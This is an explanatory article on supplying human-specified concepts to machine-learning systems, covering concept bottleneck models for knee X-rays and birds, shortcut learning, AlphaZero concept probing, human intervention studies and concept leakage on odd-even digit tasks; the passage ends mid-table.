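# Supplying human-specified concepts to a learner's representation as an alignment intervention

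## What it means to supply a concept to a learning system

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples, and they can do well on those examples by relying on features that no person would have chosen. Some methods address this by giving the system variables that people care about. A *concept*, in this field, is a variable that a person can name and judge, such as "bone spur present" or "pedestrian ahead". Researchers supply concepts to image classifiers, robots and language models to make them easier to explain or more accurate. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, researchers hope that a system built on human concepts will be easier to direct and correct.

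### A right answer from the wrong variable

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and reports whether a lung has collapsed. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that shows up on the image. If every patient with a collapsed lung at one hospital already had a drain when the X-ray was taken, and nobody else did, a program that only detects drains would be right every time there. But it would miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such problems in medical imaging, lists chest drains among the documented stand-ins for the disease.

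The program is a neural network. An image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces the answer. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and they make up its *representation* of the image. A *label* is the answer that someone attached to a training image, here "collapsed" or "not collapsed". The *training loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and training gradually adjusts the network's internal settings, its weights, to reduce it. If drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in the training images, detecting either one gives the same loss. The two methods give different answers only under *distribution shift*, when the cases in use differ from those in training.

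The shift can be as ordinary as a change of hospital. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models did well on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on a collection from a single region showed a similar drop, though the researchers had expected such a collection to be safer. Networks are also very good at finding stand-ins. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans, and it worked moderately well.

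### Where the concept enters

A designer can make the concept a required intermediate prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of named concepts, and a second part, usually a simple one, computes the answer from those predictions alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on such models, gives the example of a room classifier that wrongly scores "bed" at 0.8 in a picture of a living room. A user who sets the score to 0 pushes the answer towards "living room" without retraining the model. Replacing a concept's value and recomputing the output is called an *intervention*.

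A lighter method leaves the network's layout alone and adds a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

The second term measures how badly some part of the representation matches the concept labels, and λ sets its weight. Training favours a representation that contains the concept, but the rest of the network may still compute its answer from something else. The X-ray program could learn to detect the edge of a collapsed lung very well and still base its answer on the drain. *Concept supervision* means training part of a representation to match outside labels, with or without a bottleneck.

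Designers can also supply concepts to systems that act in the world. These systems have a policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, and many learn it from a reward function, which scores what they do. A designer can add a human-defined variable as an input to either one, such as the distance between a robot arm and a person, or the position of the ball for an agent that plays Pong. Adding a variable to the policy lets the agent respond to more things, while adding it to the reward changes what training favours. Changing the reward has a much stronger effect, and is riskier if the variable is badly chosen.

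Finally, researchers can edit a model after training. They look for a steering vector, a direction *v* in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. While the model runs, they replace the activations *z* with *z* + α*v*, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. This method needs no retraining, but it works only if the model has already formed the concept and researchers can find it.

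The bottleneck is the only one of these routes that forces the learner to compute its answer from the concept values, but it does not determine what those values come to represent.

### The alignment argument

The case for doing any of this as an alignment measure runs roughly as follows.

1. People phrase instructions, rules and corrections in their own concepts. "Stop for pedestrians" is about pedestrians, whatever pattern of pixels they produce.
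2. Training constrains what a system does on the training cases. It leaves open which internal variables produce that behaviour.
3. Where those variables and the human concepts come apart, the system's behaviour follows its own variables. A correction phrased in the human concept then has nothing in the system to attach to.
4. If the system computes with the human concept, a person who changes the concept's value changes the behaviour, and behaviour in new situations follows the concept, as the person intended.

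Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. Their examples include an image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to its having no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. They also note that an adult will struggle to agree on a fair split of juice with a young child who believes that a taller glass always holds more, even if both are fair-minded. But they raise a difficulty with supplying concepts through labels. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the pointing fits both. Similarly, a network can apply "pedestrian" correctly to every training image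 and still have tied the word to crosswalks, so the fourth step of the argument needs more than matching labels.

An earlier paper gives part of the argument a mathematical form. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone act and infers the reward behind the actions. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery stands in a closed courtyard and she does not realise that she could cut through an unlocked building. She goes for fast food. A learner that assumes she sees every route concludes that she prefers fast food. The paper bounds the resulting loss of performance by

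$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here *T* describes how actions *a* in situations *s* really turn out, *T̃* describes how Alice believes they turn out, |*R*|^max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The factor in γ is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so for a far-sighted agent a small mistake about someone's concepts can do a lot of damage. In simulated mazes built on Alice's story, the standard learner was confidently wrong about the preferred goal, while a learner that inferred the reward and the person's understanding together got it right. A hundred participants who were shown the same paths made judgments much like the second learner's.

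This supports only a narrower claim than the full argument. The better learner modelled which concepts Alice had and which one she lacked, but nobody changed the concepts the learner itself would use to act.

### Whether learners find human concepts unaided

Supplying concepts to a learner could be unnecessary if the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is correct. It holds that the structure of the physical world pushes very different learners towards the same concepts. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds only to its angle of rotation, and noise wipes out nearly all other information about the gear. Any learner that predicts the machine efficiently will therefore track the angle. According to the hypothesis, most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range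 of capable learners will form them without being taught.

The cleanest evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, because it learned only by playing itself, whereas language models learn from text that already contains human concepts. Language models do seem to pick up those concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that models trained to predict words capture relationships among concepts much as people do, with gaps in real-world grounding and abstract reasoning. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested AlphaZero for over a hundred human chess concepts using *probes*, which are simple formulas, here weighted sums, fitted to predict a concept from a network's activations without changing the network. They probed every layer at many stages of training. The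 probes could predict many of the concepts after about 32,000 training steps, and by 128,000 steps the network's relative values for pawns, knights and queens were close to those in beginners' books.

A broader literature compares networks with one another. Its best-known claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that representations grow more alike as models grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when the two representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which input goes with which, recomputing the score each time, and counting only similarity beyond that chance level. Most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs are closest to which, if not on how close. In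 the continuing dispute, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that rival measures give different results partly because they test different strengths of alignment. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights resemble each other more than trained ones do, which suggests that much of the likeness comes from shared design. Because all of these studies compare networks only with other networks, even perfect agreement could reflect a shared concept that no person has.

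Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* explains why some work would remain even if the hypothesis is true. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, yet no single variable in it stands for "tree". In a neural network, "tree" often does correspond to one neuron or one direction in the activations, but someone still has to find it and make the system's goals depend on it. Wentworth regards this as the hard part. He put the chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal version of human values at about 70%. Given that, he put the chance that further training on human feedback would latch onto it at only 10–20%. The feedback has to be good enough to pick out the right concept, yet too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the feedback process instead. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate how a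 system can have a concept without acting on it. If the hypothesis is true, supplying a concept would take fewer labels and would mostly mean selecting one the network already has and connecting it to the system's goals. The drain detector would still need to be supplied with concepts, because a network with one narrow task at one hospital has little pressure to learn what a lung is.

### Concepts that people lack

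The opposite worry is that capable systems form concepts that people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that human and machine concepts overlap only in part. They argue that larger models will not close this gap, and that it should widen as systems surpass human performance.

AlphaZero also provides evidence for this side. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and kept those expressed better in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four top grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before being shown examples of these concepts, and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Performance rose on 8 of 13 concepts and fell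 on 2. With four players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice at looking for strange moves. McGrath and colleagues had found that the human concept of "threats", as scored by a standard chess program, became easier to read from AlphaZero as it improved, and then harder again.

How far this generalises probably depends on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of everyday objects such as dogs and tables will stay stable, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than the one people use, and that theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics will drift. A list of concepts written by people may therefore leave out some that the system needs, and a system confined to that list will then either perform worse or find a way around it. Hewitt and colleagues instead extend the vocabulary by training new "words" that a user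 can put into a prompt, such as one for response length, while leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

### Four questions to ask of each system

*Is the concept encoded?* The natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. Before the report a listener's uncertainty is 1 bit, the size of one yes-or-no question at even odds. If the friend is always right, the report removes all of it, and the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the friend guesses blindly, it is 0. If the friend is right nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

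$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is what remains of it for someone who knows *Y*. A friend who always names the wrong side also provides a full bit, because a listener who knows the habit can reverse the report. So a representation can contain all the information about a concept while its values mean something other than their name.

An X-ray's pixels already contain everything a network could extract about a bone spur, because a fixed computation cannot add information about its input. The network can make that information easier to read, and probes measure how easy it is to read. A probe's score therefore needs baselines. McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the raw chess board and on an untrained network.

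A network can represent a concept without making much use of it. In AlphaZero, a score called "imbalance", which compares the two sides' mixes of pieces, was readable from early layers but not by the end of the network's main trunk. It also had almost no weight in a formula fitted to the network's evaluations. Fitted formulas show only correlation, though, and a better test is to change something and observe the output. *RoentMod* describes software that adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Given the edited X-rays, existing models raised their estimates for other diseases as well.

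Bottleneck models rest on the assumption, stated by Knab and colleagues, that the input holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are fixed. An incomplete list of concepts violates this assumption. Suppose the task is to say whether two coins match, and the only concept is "the first coin shows heads". A model can get that concept right every time and still do no better than chance on the task, because the answer also depends on the second coin.

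*Does behaviour improve against a fair comparison?* Almost any extra training usually helps, so a gain over an untreated model is weak evidence. Before they approached the grandmasters, Schut and colleagues taught their concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and they trained other copies of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies that studied a concept improved more, so the gain came from the choice of positions and not just from having a stronger teacher. For a model trained on concept labels, a fair comparison is a model of the same size trained on the same images, with the concept-label budget spent on additional ordinary labels. The test cases should include some where the concept appears without its usual stand-in, or the reverse, such as a collapsed lung without a drain.

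## Concept bottleneck models for knee X-rays and birds

Much of the research on supplying concepts to image classifiers goes back to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on arthritic knees and photographs of birds. It tested whether a network loses accuracy when it must first predict named concepts, and whether someone can then improve its answers by correcting those concepts. In 2009, researchers had built face and animal recognisers that used named attributes. Neural networks trained directly from image to answer soon outperformed them, and many people concluded that using understandable concepts reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested that belief with modern networks. The field has grown quickly since then. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

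### The two datasets

The 36,369 X-rays come from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The task is to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's score of arthritis severity, which runs from 0 to 3 in this version. The concepts are features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The project's radiologists had scored 18 such features. Koh and colleagues kept 10, because the other 8 were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and including them made the predicted grades worse.

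These concept labels partly depend on the grade. Nobody had scored most of the features for patients who never showed clear arthritis, so the researchers entered zeros for those features. The concepts then could not separate the two lowest grades, so the researchers merged those grades.

The bird dataset, usually called CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without special knowledge of birds marked 312 attributes in each photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape, and they often disagreed. One might call a belly red and another call it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112. The vote removes noise, but the labels now describe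 the species instead of the photograph, so a crow whose wings are hidden still counts as black-winged. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that this step introduces artefacts. Later researchers mostly reuse the processed version, so the problem has spread to their work.

### Three ways to train the model

A concept bottleneck model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *x* is the image, *g* predicts a value for each of *k* concepts, and *f* predicts the answer from those values. Koh and colleagues converted an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to *k* units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept label. For the X-rays, *f* was a small three-layer network, while for the birds it was a single layer that scored each species by a weighted sum of the concepts.

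Each training example *i* has an image *x*ᵢ, concept labels *c*ᵢ and a correct answer *y*ᵢ. Let *L*_C be the total error across all the concepts and *L*_Y the error on the answer. The paper compares three training schemes.

In the *independent* scheme, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

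The *sequential* scheme trains *g* in the same way and then freezes it. But *f* now learns from the predicted concepts, mistakes included:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i)$$

The *joint* scheme trains both parts at once:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\big]$$

Here the answer loss also trains *g*, so it can change what the concept units compute. The weight λ limits this effect. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. When λ is very large, the concepts take priority and the result approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues tried several values and, among the models that predicted the concepts well, kept the one with the best task accuracy. Its λ was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

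### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The table gives errors on images not used in training. X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and the true score. Bird species errors are the share of photographs misclassified, and bird concept errors are the share of attribute predictions that were wrong. The standard model has the same layers as the bottleneck models but no concept loss, so its concept errors come from linear probes fitted afterwards.

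| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the joint and sequential models had a lower error than the standard model (0.418 against 0.441). On birds, the standard model did best, misidentifying 17.5% of photographs, against 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two bottleneck models. The joint model may have done better than those two because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task.

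The multitask model is the most informative comparison. It learned from the same concept labels, but only through an additional loss on its last layer, without a bottleneck. It had the lowest error of any model on birds, and on X-rays it achieved about two thirds of the joint model's gain over the standard model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra labels, whether or not the model has to predict the answer from the concepts. However, a person can't change the multitask model's answer by correcting its concept predictions, because they are a separate output that has no effect on the answer.

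The probe results are evidence about whether networks learn human concepts without being trained on them. Probes could partly read the concepts from the standard model, but clearly less well than from a model trained on those concepts. A network that learned only to grade knees had not organised its activations around the features radiologists name, or at least not in a way that a weighted sum could recover.

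### The saving in training data

On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard model trained on all of it. There was no comparable saving in data on the birds, though the joint model did slightly better than the standard model when data were scarce.

Each X-ray in the bottleneck model's training set has ten concept scores as well as a grade, so a quarter of the images carries 2.75 times as many labels as the full set of grades. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra labeling can still be worthwhile in medicine, because a new X-ray requires a patient to undergo a procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can add a few scores with little extra effort. They did not test how well a model would do if doctors spent the same effort grading more knees.

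*Concept Bottleneck Models* analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly, to show when concepts should reduce the amount of data a model needs. The image is a list of *d* random numbers. Each of the *k* concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A standard model fits the target directly from the *d* inputs. An independent bottleneck fits the concepts from the inputs and uses a separate sample of the same size to fit the target from the concepts. Neither model can predict the noise, so the paper compares their *excess error*, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

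With *n* training examples and *n* large, the standard model's excess error is about *d*(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/*n*, because it estimates *d* weights from a target that contains both kinds of noise. For the bottleneck, learning the concepts adds about *d*σ_C²/*n*, since only concept noise interferes at that stage. Learning the target from the concepts adds at most *k*σ_Y²/*n*, since that stage has only *k* weights to estimate. Dividing one total by the other gives the bound:

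$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{d\,\sigma_C^2 + k\,\sigma_Y^2}{d\,(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a target noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the numerator is 1,000 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 110 and the denominator is 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100. The ratio is at most 0.1, so the bottleneck has no more than a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. If there are as many concepts as inputs, the bound is 1, so an improvement is not guaranteed.

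A tenfold reduction in excess error can be a small reduction in total error. With 10,000 examples and inputs of variance 1, the formulas give a total error of about 1.22 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck, because 1.1 of each is noise that no model can remove. The analysis also assumes that the target depends on the image only through the listed concepts, so it does not cover incomplete lists. It is doubtful that the X-ray data meet the analysis's main condition, that the concepts be less noisy than the target. Two radiologists graded each knee and a third settled certain disagreements, while a single reader assigned most of the concept scores.

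### Editing a concept

On the X-rays, an intervention replaces one of the ten predicted concept scores with the true one. Koh and colleagues used the validation set, a portion of the data kept for such choices, to rank the concepts by how much correcting each one helped, then corrected them in that order for every knee. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much bigger improvement than any choice of training scheme had produced.

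Correcting a concept takes an extra step for birds because, in the sequential and joint models, *f* receives raw scores that can take any value, and no particular score obviously means "present". The researchers entered a score near the top of the range seen in training (the 95th percentile) for an attribute that was present, and one near the bottom (the 5th) for an attribute that was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, since saying that a wing is red implies that it isn't black. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They corrected the groups in random order, and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

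Such an edit changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling may go along with severe arthritis without causing it. Marking a knee as swollen can make the model's grade more accurate, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. A correction therefore works when the concept is good evidence for the answer, but it doesn't show what treating the swelling would do.

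Correcting the concepts sometimes changed which models were more accurate. On X-rays, the independent model had the highest grade error of the three bottleneck models before correction and the lowest after all ten concepts were corrected. Its answer predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. The answer predictors in the sequential and joint models had learned from predicted values, which are distributed differently.

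In an extreme case, a joint model for X-rays with λ set to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly *worse*. The concept loss had so little weight that the units no longer matched the concepts they were named for. Suppose the "bone spur" unit settles at 0.3 for severe knees and 0.1 for mild ones, because *f* has learned to read those values. A radiologist who sees a spur and enters 1 gives *f* a number it never received in training, and also erases any extra information the unit carried, which is known as leakage. The value 0.01 had worked well for birds, where the losses take a different form and 112 concepts contribute to the sum, so a designer cannot assume that a λ that is safe for one task is safe for another.

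Good concept accuracy does not guarantee that corrections will work. When the researchers replaced the three-layer *f* for X-rays with a single layer, corrections helped less, even though concept and task accuracy before correction hardly changed. They could not explain why. Finding out whether people can correct a system therefore requires testing corrections directly.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

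Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts make a model more reliable when nobody is there to correct it. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test they shuffled the pairings, so robins might appear on grassy plains, and a model that had learned the background instead of the bird would fail.

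The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The researchers attribute the difference to concepts being shared across species. In training, each species appears against one kind of background, so the background predicts the species perfectly. But many species have black wings, and they appear against many kinds of background, so the background is a poor predictor of black wings. A network trained to detect black wings is therefore more likely to rely on the wings themselves. The protection was only partial, and the bottleneck models' concept errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs.

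Koh and colleagues would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this effect. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) provides evidence for this view from a task in which models distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matches the type of bird. Retraining an ordinary linear bottleneck with only the concepts that describe birds raised its accuracy on the two groups with mismatched backgrounds by about 13 percentage points. Retraining it with only the background concepts lowered accuracy on those groups by 11 and 7.5 points. A concept such as "water" has a clear meaning, but a model that relies on it will fail when the background does not match the bird, which is the kind of failure the bottleneck was supposed to prevent.

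The design of the concept layer also matters. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) repeated the changed-background test with newer models that represent each concept as a vector computed from the image. Plain bottlenecks did better on the shuffled backgrounds than the paper's own design, possibly because a single number per concept can carry little information about the background. That advantage disappeared when the concept list was incomplete.

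The bird models' concepts may also not mean what their names suggest. Because every bird of a species carries the same labels, a network can recognise the species and then produce that species' list of attributes. *SUB* (2025) tested this with synthetic pictures in which a bird has one attribute swapped for another that its species lacks. Concept models that predicted up to 96.7% of attributes correctly on ordinary photographs detected the new attribute at most 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for human annotators. Some of the models may simply tend to predict "absent", which is usually right for birds, but that too would mean that high concept accuracy overstates how well a model detects attributes. A person who corrects such a model can still change its answer, because *f* responds to whatever value it receives. Without corrections, the model offers little assurance about a bird with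 an unusual combination of features.

### When the corrector is fallible

All the corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments came from an *oracle*, a program that looked up the true value in the dataset and never made a mistake. They therefore call the bird results optimistic. For the X-rays, most of the true values were one radiologist's readings, so the results are a hint that a radiologist working with the model could outperform either alone. Koh and colleagues say that confirming this would take careful studies with people.

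In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured how much a bottleneck model's accuracy depends on the oracle correcting its concepts being right. They generated pictures of two types of imaginary robot that differ in features such as head and foot shape, so they knew both the true concepts and the rule connecting them to the answer. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A bottleneck model with the right list of concepts started at 84.5% and rose to 92.0% when an error-free oracle corrected everything. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the initial 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot. But accuracy was only 86.6% with up to three corrections and 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept, probably because a fallible expert who makes more corrections starts to overwrite predictions that were already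 right.

A corrector's average reliability is a poor guide to its usefulness. Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model make the corrections. It too was right about 80% of the time, but its corrections left accuracy slightly lower than no correction. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept the bottleneck model most often got wrong. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, the correctors' gains in accuracy swapped as well.

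Well-meant constraints can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The same researchers barred the model from counting knees as evidence against a robot type, a rule a designer might impose because both types can have knees and the model detects them no better than chance. Accuracy without corrections went up, so a designer who looked only at that would have approved the change. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 percentage points, down from about 8, because the model no longer used the concept that most needed correcting.

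People who label concepts are sometimes wrong and often unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to label bird photographs with probabilities, so that someone who couldn't see the tail could spread their answer over several tail shapes. They then gave these judgments to trained models as corrections. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels helped the models handle such corrections but did not solve the problem, and in simulations too much uncertainty in training hurt performance. A system that treats every human correction as certain will therefore sometimes make worse predictions than it would have made without the correction.

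### Studies of people at work

In the studies so far, people working with concept models have gained less than the oracle experiments suggest. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 12 clinicians with expertise in skin disease diagnose ten images each, with a bottleneck model as a second opinion. Seven used sliders to change the model's concepts, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered its diagnosis. These seven clinicians diagnosed correctly 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who changed nothing, but a study of 12 people is too small to show whether the difference is real.

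In a companion study, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Across the two studies, the corrected concepts were often more accurate than the model's own, but they mostly did not improve its answers. The exception was Blackjack with a model that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the shared concepts differently from the people correcting it. For example, a clinician corrects the feature that matters most to clinicians, but *f* may hardly use it. Participants also made some changes just to see how the model would respond.

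The largest test, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. In it, 705 people judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used six concepts and were right on eight of each person's ten items. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could edit the concepts too. These four groups scored 73%, 79%, 82% and 83% on sparrows, and 76%, 81%, 83% and 83% on emails. In both tasks, people who saw or could edit the concepts did better than those who worked alone, but not significantly better overall than those who saw only the model's answer.

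In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the concepts the model had predicted wrongly and 5% of those it had predicted correctly. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's sparrow score to 86%, significantly above that of the group that saw only the answer. The people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, although excluding the non-editors made no such difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues think that editing helps when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check. A striped chest is easier to verify than "time pressure" in an email, which is a matter of opinion. They had also picked photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, so the sparrow result reflects good conditions for editing.

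### Corrections that contain the answer

Some experiments described as human intervention involve no human, and the correction may give the model information that a person could not know. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary language. A model that handles both images and text writes several captions for each image, a program removes any species or category names, and a separate text classifier predicts the answer from the captions alone. This method identified 76.9% of the birds correctly without anyone labelling a concept. To find which phrases the classifier relies on, the researchers delete phrases from the captions and measure how far the score for the correct class falls. The phrases whose deletion lowers the score most become that class's concepts.

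For their intervention test, they took the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong and added to each caption the top-ranked phrase for the image's true class. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three datasets, and on birds from 41.7% to 55.5%. But choosing that phrase requires knowing the true class, and the phrase ranks first because it pushes the classifier towards that class. Nobody checked whether the feature was visible in the image. The test shows that the classifier responds to its captions, but the added phrases partly reveal the correct class. Phrases written by someone who sees the image but doesn't know the class would give a better estimate of what a person could contribute.

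A milder form of this problem affects the original bird experiment. The oracle took its corrections from species-level labels, so each one described a typical member of the true species. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by marking attributes as absent when that part of the bird wasn't visible. Still, a series of such corrections comes close to giving the model a standard description of the species. Collins and colleagues found that models did markedly better with species-level corrections than with individual annotators' labels for the specific photograph. The X-ray result is less vulnerable to this problem because radiologists scored most of its concepts separately for each knee, and two knees with the same grade can have different scores.

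## Hidden information in concept scores, shown on odd and even digits

Some of the X-ray models became less accurate when someone entered the true concept values, because their concept scores contained information that the true values lack. This leakage is hard to measure in X-rays because nobody knows exactly how much the named concepts should reveal about the grade. For handwritten digits, that amount is easy to calculate. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a model that classifies a digit as odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5".

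### The honest ceiling

Suppose all ten digits appear equally often, and a predictor receives the true value of both concepts. If the digit is a 4 the answer is "even", and if it is a 5 the answer is "odd". That settles a fifth of the images. The other eight digits all arrive as "neither", and four of them are odd and four even, so the predictor can only guess. Its best possible accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

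A model that does reliably better than 60% is getting information from somewhere other than the two concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues ran a more extreme version. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and the true concept labels now allowed at most 50% accuracy. They trained the model sequentially, so the network that produced the two concept probabilities was trained without odd-or-even labels. The second network, which predicted odd or even from those probabilities, was right 69% of the time.

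Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the test with all ten digits and again with the two concept digits removed. Their concept digits were 3 and 4, which doesn't change the ceilings. They also compared *soft* concepts, where the model passes on the probability, with *hard* ones, where it rounds the probability to 0 or 1 first. With all ten digits, hard concepts gave 59.6% and soft ones 64.2%. With the concept digits removed, the figures were 50.5% and 67.3%. Soft concepts exceeded the ceiling in both cases, while hard concepts stayed at it.

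### Why it happens without any training on the task

A network's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the network has drawn between 4s and everything else. Every 0, 7 and 9 should get a low probability, but how low varies with the general shape of the digit. Shape is related to parity in this set of images. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Both concept scores correlated strongly with that position (−0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5").

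An artificial dataset from Lockhart and colleagues makes the mechanism easier to see. Points on a plane form four clusters, and the concept amounts to whether a point is in the upper half. The scores below assume, for illustration, that the network computes 1/(1 + e^(−height)).

| Height of cluster | True concept | Concept score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
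| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

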